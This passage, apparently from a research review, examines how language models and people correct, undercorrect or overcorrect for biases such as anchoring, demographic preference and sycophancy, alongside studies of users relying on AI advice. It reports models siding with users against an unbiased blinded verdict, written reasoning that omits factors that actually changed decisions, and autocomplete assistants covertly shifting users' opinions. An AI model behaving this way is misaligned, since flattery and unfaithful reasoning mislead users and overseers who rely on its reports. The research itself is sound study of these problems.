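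Four of the tested configurations gave lower estimates after learning that the outcome had happened. The average drop was at least 1.2 percentage points for gpt-6.1-sol, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.3 for Gemini 3.8 Flash on its low setting, and 2.4 for Gemini 3.8 Flash on its high setting. Jhang had planned to test for a rise, so these results are exploratory.

To test whether the instruction caused the drop, Jhang removed it but still asked for the prediction the model would have made. Without the instruction, Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates were 3.9 points higher. The instruction therefore made the model overcorrect if learning the outcome had first raised its estimates, or correct for a bias it didn't have. For Gemini 3.8 Flash on the high setting, removing the instruction raised estimates by only 0.85 points, not enough to return them to the baseline. Something else must explain most of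 that drop, perhaps the wording of a question about the past. The instruction's effects were also smaller than the five points Jhang had chosen in advance as the smallest difference of interest.

Kraishan's largest reliable reversal was on framing. People tend to choose a safe option when the options are described as gains, and a gamble when the same options are described as losses. All seven models moved the opposite way, with an average score of −0.336. Their answers on loss aversion, confirmation bias and sticking with a failing project also tended to go against the human pattern, but five questions per bias were too few to establish those reversals.

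Kraishan tentatively reads the reversals as overcorrection. Training on human preferences may have reduced human-like biases so far that it produced the opposite ones. A researcher could test this by checking whether the same model showed the human bias before that training and the reversal after it. The reversal also appeared in models that did no reasoning before they answered, so any overcorrection probably happened in training, unlike that of a judge who suspects a bias and adjusts a particular answer. For loss aversion, Kraishan suggests that the models may instead have been choosing the option with the best average payoff, which would not be an error.

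In Bose's framing test with the textbook scenario, gpt-oss-120B showed almost no framing effect (0.02) when the prompt did not mention the experiment, and a strong effect in the human direction (0.62) when it did. Bose then added a sentence describing the model as sceptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others. When the prompt included this sentence and mentioned the experiment, the effect reversed to −0.32. This resembles an unneeded correction, because the model had shown hardly any bias when the experiment was not mentioned. But the added sentence may instead have led the model to do the opposite of what the experiment was known to show, and the result comes from a single scenario.

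### Where anchoring arises inside a model

If an anchor affects a model early in its processing, a later instruction to ignore it might come too late to undo the effect. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each building on the one before. To find where anchors matter, Huang, Bie and colleagues disrupted Llama-3.1-8B's processing of a prompt, restored one piece of it at a time and measured how far each piece brought back the original answer. On the ten questions they examined, the anchor's words mattered mainly in the early layers.

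Owusu and colleagues found that the location of the connections that carry an anchor's influence depends on the model. They put a sentence about a slot machine before each of 100 multiple-choice questions and compared prompts where the machine stopped on a number with prompts where a meaningless placeholder replaced the number. The connections were again mostly early in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were in the middle and later layers in Qwen2.5-7B.

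An instruction that comes after the anchor may still influence an effect that starts in early layers. In models of this kind, the internal representation of each word depends only on that word and the words before it. A later warning therefore cannot change how the model has represented the anchor, but it can change how the model uses that representation when producing the answer. Bose's results on known facts suggest that an anchor in the prompt need not affect the answer. The warning to GPT-4.1 also changed how the prior score affected its marks, though it did not remove the total shift.

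A direct test would place the same warning before the anchor in some prompts and after it in others. If early processing is the obstacle, the warning should work better when it comes first. Wilson and colleagues varied the timing with students and found no clear difference. But a model could answer thousands of times, which would make a small difference much easier to detect.

Owusu and colleagues also found that high and low anchors work through largely the same connections. About two-thirds of the strongest connections for one were among the strongest for the other. A person who corrects by adding or subtracting has to know which way the anchor pulled, but weakening the shared connections would reduce the pull in both directions without requiring any theory of the bias.

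Huang, Zhang and colleagues identified a pattern in a model's internal activity that accompanied each family of biases and subtracted it while the model was answering. This reduced the share of biased answers by 26–32%. The judgment biases, including anchoring, needed a strong intervention in the early layers, which in Qwen2.5-72B lowered scores on tests of other abilities by up to 19 percentage points. Owusu and colleagues found that the training that turns a basic model into an assistant changes which connections matter most, so such a fix may not last, and developers would have to check it again after each round of training.

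Leaving the anchor out is easier than getting a model to ignore it. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend removing irrelevant scores from the prompt where the workflow allows, the same advice Wilson and Brekke give people.

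## Tests of language models told to disregard race, gender or the user's side

Race and gender are harder to remove from a prompt than an irrelevant number, because names, pronouns and life histories reveal them. Someone who asks a model to settle a quarrel also usually says which side is their own. Telling the model to disregard this information is easier than removing it.

A model can decide the same case again without the information, which gives every decision its own blinded baseline as an estimate of *T*. Errors in opposite directions therefore cannot cancel out the way the bicycle buyers' errors did in their average.

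### Fairer between groups, further from the blinded answer

Christian and Mazor tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in this way. Their 520 prompts covered 65 decisions, each in eight versions describing a man or a woman who was Asian, Black, Hispanic or white. They took the decisions from an existing collection but rebuilt the prompts from templates, because the original wording varied with race and gender. For example, a 60-year-old army recruit was "young" in some of the original versions and "elderly" in others, so a model could have treated them differently without any racial bias.

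They measured each answer in log odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". At zero the two answers are equally likely, and at 1.34 the chance of a "yes" is 79%. The table shows how far, on average, the answers were from the blinded ones.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
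| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |

All three instructions moved the answers further from the blinded ones. The last moved them the most, although it was a direct request for *T*, much like the one people receive in the hypothetical design in hindsight research. The instructions did mostly reduce the differences between groups, but both models still favoured Black people under all three, and Qwen's preference for women grew slightly under two.

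An instruction to ignore gender can close the gap between women and men while moving a model's answers further from those it would give without knowing the applicant's gender. Suppose a model would approve a loan with a probability of 50% if it did not know the applicant's gender, but 55% for a woman and 45% for a man if it did. The bank then adds an instruction to ignore gender, and the probability becomes 80% for both. The gap has gone, but each probability is now 30 points from the original 50% instead of 5. The model would pass an audit that compared only women with men, even though the bank is now making loans that the model might have refused without knowing the applicant's gender. Something similar happened in the experiment. When told to ignore race and gender, both models were more inclined to say "yes" than when they lacked the information.

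Failed correction does not explain all of the growth in the gaps. Christian and Mazor describe a single set of 65 blinded prompts, which apparently did not contain the instructions. An instruction can change a model's answers even when there is no bias to correct, as the warning about prior scores did when GPT-4.1 had no prior score to disregard. A fairer baseline would add the same instruction to the blinded prompts. Log odds also make some changes look larger than they are. Moving from a 99% chance of "yes" to 99.99% is a shift of 4.6 in log odds, but the decision stays the same. Both models are now well behind the most capable models, and newer ones may respond differently.

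In some cases an instruction reversed which group a model favoured. In a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 at first favoured male applicants by 0.67, but favoured female applicants by 1.95 when asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's gender. Qwen at first favoured female applicants by 0.22, then favoured male applicants by 1.19 after being told not to discriminate. Both models overcorrected, leaving a larger difference between men and women than before. Christian and Mazor chose this case to illustrate the reversal, so it does not show how often reversals occur.

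They also showed each model the full case, followed by a blinded version without race and gender, and asked it to answer as if it had seen only the blinded version. Neither model then showed a significant preference for any group, but with the full case still in the conversation, the average distance from the blinded answers was 3.81 for Qwen and 7.25 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 had become too ready to say "yes" and Qwen too ready to say "no".

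### Asking a blinded copy

Christian and Mazor's solution is **self-blinding**. A model sends the case, without the biasing information, to a fresh copy of itself and reads the copy's answer. They gave both models a tool for this, describing it as a way to test how the model would respond without the previous context.

The models sometimes used the tool to call a copy of themselves without being told to. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen called a copy 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24%. When asked what they would have decided without knowing race and gender, Qwen called one 8% of the time and GPT-4.1 35%. An instruction not to discriminate almost never led to a call, perhaps because it doesn't mention missing information. With no instruction, Qwen never used the tool and GPT-4.1 used it 3% of the time.

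The blinding was often incomplete. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender to the copy, but it left in a "he" or "she" in 33% of its calls after the instruction to ignore and in 18% after the other instruction. Qwen did so in 78% and 65% of its calls, respectively. Sometimes a model left out the question, as if the copy could see the rest of the conversation.

Christian and Mazor wrote the blinded prompts themselves and passed the copy's replies to the models, to see what they would do with a good answer. Both models usually accepted the copy's decision. Their answers no longer significantly favoured any group and came closer to the blinded baseline than under any other method. This closeness is partly true by definition, since the copy's answer is the blinded baseline. The experiment shows that the models will defer to a copy, but not that they can correct for a bias. Self-blinding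 is a form of the avoidance that Wilson and Brekke recommend to people, except that a model can do it even after seeing the information.

Blinding also depends on knowing what to remove. Deleting the word "female" or "Black" will not hide the person's gender or race if the case still mentions a women's college or a church. Blinding also doesn't help when the removed information matters to the decision.

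### Taking the user's side

Language models also tend towards sycophancy, siding with users or telling them what they want to hear. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates over washing up, with an account from each party. The model always saw both accounts. Only the labels changed, with each party called "me" in half of the prompts and "them" in the other half. An unbiased judge would give the same verdict whichever party was "me", so the correct difference between verdicts here is zero.

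With no instruction, Qwen's support for a party was 16.10 higher in log odds when that party was the user, and GPT-4.1's was 9.34 higher. Qwen's bias stayed above 11 under every instruction. GPT-4.1's bias shrank under most of them but remained significant. But when the user told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic or biased in their favour, the difference became −5.94, a clear bias against the user.

This is the best evidence so far of a language model overcorrecting while it answers. The bias was large, the unbiased difference is known, and adding one sentence reversed the direction of the model's bias. GPT-4.1 corrected by 15.28 for a bias of 9.34. Because the correction was less than twice the bias, the average difference was still smaller than it was without the request. But the average is an incomplete summary, because GPT-4.1 sided against the user in a minority of disputes even without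 an instruction. The request may also have worked as evidence against the user. A person who asks a friend not to take their side may suspect that they are in the wrong, and a model could have learned to respond to that hint.

Christian and Mazor then gave each model the verdict that a copy of it had reached when the parties were identified only by letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 accepted 83% of the verdicts that favoured the user and 76% of those that did not. Qwen accepted 94% and 89%. Significant sycophancy remained, though much less than with instructions alone. They conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", since they had an unbiased answer and overruled it.

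The figures support a weaker conclusion. Each party was the user in half of the prompts, so about half of the blinded verdicts should have favoured the user. GPT-4.1 therefore overruled about 17% of the verdicts for the user and 24% of those against, which means roughly two-fifths of its overrides hurt the user. A general tendency to reject the copy's verdict, combined with the existing bias towards the user, could produce this pattern without the model representing its own choice as biased. Self-blinding does at least let anyone read the copy's verdict and see when the model departed from it.

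### Biases that models do not mention

Reading a model's reasoning is a less reliable check. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for factors that influence a model's decisions but are missing from its written reasoning. For each of three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions), a language model read 30 sample cases and proposed attributes that might affect the outcome. The researchers' software then took many cases, produced two versions of each that differed in one attribute, and compared the decisions. An attribute counted as an unmentioned bias if it had a significant effect and was mentioned as a factor in the reasoning in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

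Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when an application included a sentence linking the applicant to a minority religion. When it approved one version of an application and rejected the other, it mentioned religion in its reasoning only 12.4% of the time. In one such pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious obstacle in one version and as acceptable in the other. People who search their memories for signs of bias may likewise find only legitimate-sounding reasons for their decisions.

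Across six models, all 22 unmentioned gender biases favoured women and all 21 unmentioned racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities. The effects were small, typically between 2 and 6 percentage points. The tally counts different tests of much the same bias separately, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. For example, three of the 22 gender biases came from GPT-4.1 in the hiring task, where the researchers signalled gender in several ways. The tally also leaves out any bias that a model openly discussed. A seventh model, Grok 4.1 Fast, brought up race far more often. It had no unmentioned biases in the admissions task, mainly because it mentioned most of the attributes, and in some cases it argued that an applicant's background "adds diversity value".

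### Has training overcorrected?

GPT-4.1's answers turned against the user because of something in the prompt, whereas a preference for women across thousands of ordinary cases is a standing tendency. If that tendency results from a correction, the developers made the correction during training. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that training models to avoid unequal outcomes may have pushed them past neutrality, but they present this as a hypothesis for which they have no direct evidence. To confirm it, researchers would have to find a bias against a group before the relevant training and a bias in its favour afterwards.

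Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, compared ten models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models chose between pairs of applicants in 177 occupations. Before post-training, they already slightly favoured women and Black applicants, and post-training made both advantages about five times as large. On this evidence, post-training strengthened an existing preference. It did not overcorrect for a bias against these groups, because the earlier versions had no such bias.

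Much of the growth in the demographic effects may come from models responding more strongly to the whole application. Post-training also made the weight on qualifications 3.4 to 4.5 times as large. The earlier versions hardly responded to anything in the applications, including qualifications, and a model that chooses almost at random cannot show much bias of any kind. They could therefore have learned a bias against Black applicants without it affecting their choices.

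The results for disability do not fit a general overcorrection either. Models penalised disabled applicants before post-training, and about two and a half times as much afterwards. Wang and colleagues examined the published safety training data of one model, Olmo 3, and found that conversations supporting equal treatment were 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. The content of the training may therefore determine which groups benefit, but data from one model is not enough to establish this.

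Whether the models have "reversed" a bias also depends on the comparison. In past experiments, employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white ones, while post-trained models favoured Black applicants by 9%. This reverses the employers' bias but amplifies the bias the same models already had before post-training.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, also compared ten models before and after post-training. Post-training made the models 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, and eight of the ten shifted in that direction. As with disability, post-training hurt a disadvantaged group, which a general overcorrection would not do. In Olmo 3, the age bias grew during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. That stage also improved the model's ability to choose applicants by their qualifications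 more than any other stage did.

The result that looks most like overcorrection comes from *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), which compared successive OpenAI models. A model from 2023 favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, one from 2024 favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and one from 2026 favoured neither. If training caused these changes, it first overshot and then corrected the overshoot. The overshoot would still have been an improvement, because the remaining bias was much smaller. But these models differ in size, data and design as well as in post-training, so the comparison cannot establish what caused the changes.

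### When the job advertisement changes the answer

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, use the term "prosocial overcorrection" for a preference that depends on the wording of a job advertisement. Six small models played a recruitment agent and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. The prompts gave the candidate's race and nothing else of substance. Each job had two advertisements, one stressing equal opportunity and the other asking for "cultural fit", polish and respect for tradition.

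| Candidate | Equal-opportunity advertisement | Cultural-fit advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 |

With the equal-opportunity advertisements, white candidates scored at least 1.1 points lower than everyone else. Gemma 3 showed the largest gap against white candidates, but Mistral scored other candidates 1.27 points lower than white ones when the advertisement stressed cultural fit.

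These ratings have no blinded baseline, so they do not show whether the advertisement raised some candidates' scores or lowered others'. Kitahara and Yamaguchi included one in a related test, where the models played a job-seeker and rated their interest in the post. Interest in the equal-opportunity jobs averaged 8.18 with no race given, 8.11 for white job-seekers and between 8.43 and 8.52 for the other groups. Interest in the cultural-fit jobs averaged 7.45 with no race given, 7.42 for white job-seekers and 6.88 for Black job-seekers. In this test, calling the job-seeker white made hardly any difference, while the other labels raised interest in the equal-opportunity jobs and lowered it in the cultural-fit jobs.

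That could be a reasonable response to the advertisement. Some of the equal-opportunity versions said that people from underrepresented backgrounds were welcome, and the agent's task was to judge how well a job suited a candidate, not how well the candidate would do it. The profile was otherwise empty, so the model had almost nothing but race to match to the advertisement. An agent who thought a Black candidate would be happier at such a company would not necessarily be correcting for a bias. The study would be stronger evidence of overcorrection if the models had been choosing whom to hire and had seen full applications.

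### Corrections based on a measured bias

Instructions leave the size of the correction to the model. When a researcher can measure the bias, she can calculate the correction instead. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, did this for a simpler bias, the tendency to prefer one answer option, such as "no", whatever the question. They took 100 calibration questions on which each option was correct equally often. A model with no preference should give every option the same average log probability on such a set, so they subtracted each option's average from its score on all the other questions:

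corrected score = log probability of the option − its average on the calibration questions.

The average serves as *b*\*, but it comes from measurement rather than belief. On a set of reading questions, the correction raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 59.0% to 87.9% and removed almost all of its preference for one option. Even a measured correction can add bias when there is little to remove. On social science questions, the same model's bias was only 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the correction roughly doubled it, presumably because the averages from 100 questions were not exact.

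Bhatt and Ivanova's measurements were also valid only for the conditions in which they made them. A correction calculated for one set of questions kept at least 80% of the usual benefit on another set only 22% of the time. A correction calculated for one model or style of prompt kept that much on another only 10% of the time. So even a true general belief, such as "this model says no too often", could lead to a wrong correction when someone words the questions differently.

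In *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the strength of the correction vary. They asked models to answer survey questions as particular people would, and found that the answers were kinder and more socially approved than those of real respondents. To estimate this leaning, they asked each question again with no description of the person. They then divided the probability of each answer *a* by its probability in the second run, raised to a power α:

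*P*\*(*a*) ∝ *P*(*a* given the person) / *P*(*a* given no description)^α.

At α = 0 the correction changes nothing, and at α = 1 it removes all of the model's default preference. For Qwen3-32B, a value of about 0.5 brought all six kinds of benevolence close to the human figures, while at 1 several fell below them. This is probably because the default answers contain information as well as bias. Most people do say that friends are important to them, so removing everything the model would say by default also removes some of what it has right. The bicycle buyer had a similar problem in deciding what fraction of an unreliable estimate to subtract.

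Developers can also build a check into training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, trained models to make stereotyped sentences less likely and the opposite sentences more likely. Their score is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotyped sentence, so 50 is neutral. Both parts of the training lower the score, and neither stops it at 50. The researchers therefore measured the score during training and, whenever it fell below 50 for one kind of bias, swapped the two sets of sentences for that kind. They also mixed some of the opposite sentences into the set the model was meant to unlearn.

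With these safeguards, Llama-3-8B's score went from 67.7 to 51.7. In a test on GPT-2 Large, the score after 1,000 steps was 53.7 with the full method and 44.7 without the mixed-in sentences. DPO, a standard method of training on preferences, kept lowering the score as training went on and would reverse the bias unless its settings were chosen precisely. These results make overcorrection from training plausible, because they show how easily training can go past neutral, but they don't show whether the companies behind commercial models let that happen. A model would also score 50 if it strongly preferred the stereotype in half of the pairs and strongly rejected it in the rest, so a score of 50 doesn't prove that a model is unbiased.

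### What would show that a model has a theory of its bias

People can correct in the wrong direction because they act on a belief about their bias. Similarly, GPT-4.1 may have turned against the user because it overestimated its own sycophancy, but nobody asked it beforehand how sycophantic it was. Without that answer, the explanation could fit any result, which is the same weakness that critics see in the flexible correction model.

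Li and colleagues offer some evidence that models recognise their biases. They showed models their own survey answers and asked whether these reflected the person described or the model's own preference. The models mostly revised the answers that had leaned furthest towards benevolence, though not by enough to match real respondents. Li and colleagues interpret this as an internal sense of bias. But the question suggested that the answer might be wrong, and a model that had chosen the kindest option on a scale could only move to a less kind one. A better test would also include accurate answers, which the models should leave alone, and answers that were not kind enough, which they should make kinder.

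The models' use of self-blinding is also weak evidence. They called a copy of themselves more often when a prompt told them to ignore race and gender, which could mean they distrusted their unaided answers. But in the disputes, GPT-4.1 called a copy most often when it had no instruction about bias, and Qwen, the more sycophantic of the two, almost never called one.

A stronger test would first measure the model's belief about its bias, as Wegener and Petty did. Suppose a model approves 55% of loan applications from women and 50% of identical applications from men. In a separate conversation, a researcher asks how gender would affect its decisions, and its answer predicts a five-point bias towards men. In new conversations, she then tells it to remove any influence of gender. If it acts on its stated belief, it should lower its approval rate for men to 45%, which would widen the gap. If the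 instruction just makes it more lenient, both rates should rise together. If it can detect its real bias despite its stated belief, the gap should close. Unlike a person, a model has no memory of the question in a new conversation, so asking first cannot affect the correction.

Even a correction that followed the model's stated belief might not reflect knowledge of its *own* bias. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about prejudice in hiring and about biased AI, and could apply that general picture to themselves. To test this, the researcher could also ask the model to predict the decisions of a second model with the opposite bias. If it made the same prediction for itself and the second model, it would have a naive theory of how AI systems are biased, but no particular insight into itself. The flexible correction model would still apply, because it requires only that a judge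 have a theory and act on it.

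## Studies of people correcting for AI advice

People increasingly see an AI system's suggestion before they make up their own minds. **AI-induced anchoring** is the pull of that suggestion on their judgment. Unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, an AI system's suggestion often carries information about the answer, so a person who removes all of its influence may discard good advice.

### Two beliefs behind one correction

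A shop manager has to forecast next week's orders. On her own she would have said 100, but an AI system suggests 160 and she drifts to 130. Researchers describe a shift like this by the **weight on advice**:

weight on advice = (final answer − answer without advice) / (advice − answer without advice).

She gave the advice a weight of (130 − 100)/(160 − 100), or 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean the advice made no difference, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it. In Scopelliti and colleagues' study, people guessing how heavy household objects were gave another person's guess a weight of about 0.2.

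Suppose the manager learns that the system was using another shop's records, so its forecast is worthless. She wants to return to 100, but if she never wrote that number down, she has to estimate how far the suggestion moved her. She says 120 if she believes it moved her by 10, 100 if she believes it moved her by 30, and 70 if she believes it moved her by 60. The last answer has a weight on advice of −0.5, which is negative because she has gone past her original estimate, away from the suggestion.

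Now suppose that the records were the right ones after all, and 150 orders come in.

| Believed pull | Forecast | Compared with her own unaided forecast (100) | Compared with the actual orders (150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | +30 | −20 |
| 10 | 120 | +20 | −30 |
| 30 | 100 | 0 | −50 |
| 60 | 70 | −30 | −80 |

Removing exactly the right amount of influence increases her error from 20 to 50. The best weight would have been 50/60, or about 0.83, so she had relied on the system too little.

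She therefore needs one belief about how wrong the AI tends to be, which determines how much weight its advice deserves, and another about how far the advice has already moved her. The formula for weighing an anchor against one's own estimate, *s*²/(*s*² + *a*²), gives the weight the advice deserves. If her forecasts have an error variance of 900 and the system's have one of 225, and the errors are independent, that weight is 0.8.

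Write *w* for the weight she thinks the advice deserves, *A* for the advice, *J* for the answer she now has in mind and *b*\* for the pull she believes it has had. She takes *J* − *b*\* to be her own opinion and moves from there towards the advice:

final answer = (*J* − *b*\*) + *w*[*A* − (*J* − *b*\*)].

Suppose she correctly thinks that the advice deserves a weight of 0.2. If she also knows that it moved her by 30, she goes back to 100 and then moves a fifth of the way to 160, which gives 112. But if she feels that the advice has not influenced her, she mistakes 130 for her own opinion and counts the advice a second time by moving a fifth of the way from 130 to 160, which gives 136.

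She wants good advice to affect her forecast, so only the excess influence is a bias. If the right weight for the advice is 0.2, her forecast should be 112, so 18 of the 30 points are bias and going back to 100 overcorrects by 12. If the right weight is 0.8, her forecast should be 148, and any move back towards 100 is a correction in the wrong direction.

### What the two beliefs predict

A general warning, such as a notice that the AI can make mistakes, gives people neither number. They have to rely on their own beliefs for both, so the same warning should lead different people to correct by different amounts. These differences could cancel out in a group's average, as the bicycle buyers' errors did.

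We would expect people who don't feel influenced by an AI's advice to make no correction for it, whatever they think of the AI. They may even move further towards the advice, as the figure of 136 shows.

The third prediction also assumes that people judge reliability by the cases they remember best. If so, a vivid mistake should make them discount an AI too heavily. If a system has been right in 90 of its last 100 forecasts, one more mistake lowers its record to about 89%, which hardly changes how much weight it deserves. But a manager who mainly remembers the week it ordered ten times too many umbrellas may stop using it.

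Finally, telling someone how far she has moved should help more than a warning, because it replaces *b*\* with the actual figure. But that figure doesn't measure how reliable the AI is, so she could still remove influence that she ought to keep.

| Prediction | Status |
|---|---|
| General warnings produce uneven corrections | Partly tested: experiments have compared average effects, not each person's correction with her own beliefs |
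| People who feel uninfluenced do not correct | Partly tested: most people felt uninfluenced and did not correct, but this does not show that the feeling was the reason |
| Vivid AI errors lead to excessive discounting | Partly tested, with mixed results |
| Feedback on one's own shift helps more than a warning | Partly tested: the evidence comes from other biases |

### Suggestions that write part of the argument

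Advice can also shift opinions, which can't be checked against a correct answer. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected what these people wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

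Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others followed this up with two more experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing. As some of them typed, GPT-3.5 suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept with the tab key. These people ended up nearly half a point more favourable to testing, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote without help. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions.

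Part of that shift could be ordinary persuasion. Someone who reads a good argument for testing and changes her mind has no reason to undo the change. But another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions shifted less. The extra shift from the live suggestions is more likely to be a bias, because the content of the arguments alone does not explain it.

The second experiment tested warnings. Several weeks beforehand, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions on topics such as fracking and the death penalty, which gave them an unbiased judgment for every participant. An assistant based on GPT-4 then made suggestions that favoured one side. The users' opinions moved towards that side, while the control group's did not. The researchers warned some people about the tool's bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards,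 but neither warning reduced the average shift.

The later warning is the purer test of correction, because someone who hears about a bias only afterwards can't resist the suggestions as she reads them and can only adjust an opinion she has already formed. Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, told Scientific American that his team had warned people to be careful both before and after, and that "nothing helped".

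The participants' beliefs suggest why the warning did not change the average shift. Science News Explores' *Sneaky* reports that three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and according to Dolan, most people denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. A warning that a tool is biased gives such a person a reason to distrust the tool, but not to think that her own opinion has moved. To test this explanation, the researchers could ask people how far they think their opinions moved, and check whether those who report larger shifts respond more to the warning. The average could also have stayed the same because some people corrected too far while others moved further towards the assistant.

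Warnings can fail even when AI output is worthless as evidence. A fabricated video doesn't show whether the person in it committed a crime, so a viewer who learns that it is fake should want to remove all of its influence. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, as its title indicates, found that such videos still influenced viewers who had been warned.

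### Warnings that name a direction

More pointed warnings have had a larger effect. For *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which the researchers had instructed to argue for the economists' view without deceiving anyone.

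Beforehand, one group saw only a waiting screen. A second group read that AI systems may be biased and are "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". A third group read that the model's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. The fourth group saw a stronger version of the third group's message, with details about the politics of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

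Agreement with the mistaken belief, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no warning, by 0.93 among those who saw the milder partisan warning and by 0.86 among those who saw the stronger one. The partisan warnings thus reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%, each significantly more than the general warning did. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34.4% of those who saw no warning abandoned it completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the stronger partisan warning.

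This fits the flexible correction model, since only the partisan warnings specified which way the AI might sway people. But those warnings also gave people a motive to resist. Those who read the stronger one wrote and argued more in the conversation, so they may have been defending their side against an opponent rather than adjusting their opinions for a suspected bias. It would help to separate these explanations if a general warning were followed by a neutral description of which way the model leans, without mentioning parties.

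Whether the warned participants corrected too little or too much depends on the standard. If the standard is the opinion each person stated before the conversation, they corrected too little, because even the strongest warning left most of the AI's influence in place. But the AI was arguing for the expert view. If the economists are right, the people who discounted it most ended up furthest from the truth.

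The partisan warnings also had little to do with the arguments people were about to read. DiGiuseppe and Robison told Democrats that the training data leaned right and Republicans that it leaned left. Each statement may be true of part of the data, but the model argued for the economists' view because the researchers had instructed it to. A participant who discounted its arguments because of its supposed politics was responding sensibly to the warning but correcting for the wrong thing.

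### Noticing the AI's mistakes

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studies people who check an AI system's work, and uses "undercorrection" for accepting a wrong suggestion and "overcorrection" for rejecting a right one. These terms describe the person's final decision, not how the suggestion affected their judgment. Someone who rejects a correct figure because she has misunderstood the task might have made the same mistake without any AI.

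The experiment had 2,784 participants. Each looked at ten tables from company reports, and each table came with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers wrote these figures but presented them as an AI's suggestions. The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. Everyone then saw the same seven tables, with four wrong suggestions and three correct ones.

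The first three suggestions made no meaningful difference to how people handled the other seven. This is only weak evidence against the prediction that errors lead to excessive discounting, because these errors were not especially vivid. They included a figure from the wrong year and two swapped digits, and a person who missed them had no reason to lose trust in the AI. Even in the later tables, participants caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the accounting rules, compared with 82% of spelling errors.

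Beck and colleagues cite contrasting research from 2015, in which Berkeley Dietvorst and others found that people became more averse to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it did better than humans overall. This is known as algorithm aversion. Both results could be right if people react strongly to errors they recognise and not at all to errors they miss. An experimenter could test this by pointing out the early errors to half of the participants.

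Participants' existing views of AI mattered more than the first three suggestions. In a survey at least a week earlier, 1,230 of the participants answered questions about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also rejected more right ones. They were more accurate on balance, which Beck and colleagues take as a sign that favourable attitudes lead to dangerous over-reliance.

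That advantage depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a sceptic is 10 percentage points less likely than an enthusiast to accept a wrong suggestion, and 10 points more likely to reject a right one. If a proportion *p* of the suggestions are wrong, the difference in accuracy is

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 10(2*p* − 1) percentage points.

In the scored part of the experiment *p* was 4/7, so this sceptic would be 1.4 points ahead. With an AI that was wrong only one time in ten, she would be 8 points behind. The experiment therefore cannot show that scepticism is generally better. It also didn't assign people to be sceptical, so the sceptics may have differed in other ways that made them more careful.

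One of the seven tables illustrates the same problem with terms. The AI's suggestion for it was correct, but participants had to know two ways of counting emissions from electricity to recognise this, and only 21% accepted it. The other 79% overcorrected by the experiment's definition. Most of them were probably just mistaken about the rules. The experiment had no group that did the task unaided, so nobody can tell how many participants the AI had pushed away from the right answer.

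Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. The extra work led them to reject fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, without making them noticeably better at telling the two apart. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other participants, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, much like the prizes in most anchoring experiments.

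Studies that include only wrong advice can measure how often people follow it, but not how often they reject correct advice. If a trial gave doctors only faulty AI diagnoses, a warning that made them reject every diagnosis would look like a complete success, even though it would seriously harm patients if the same AI were usually right. Including correct diagnoses in realistic proportions would reveal that harm.

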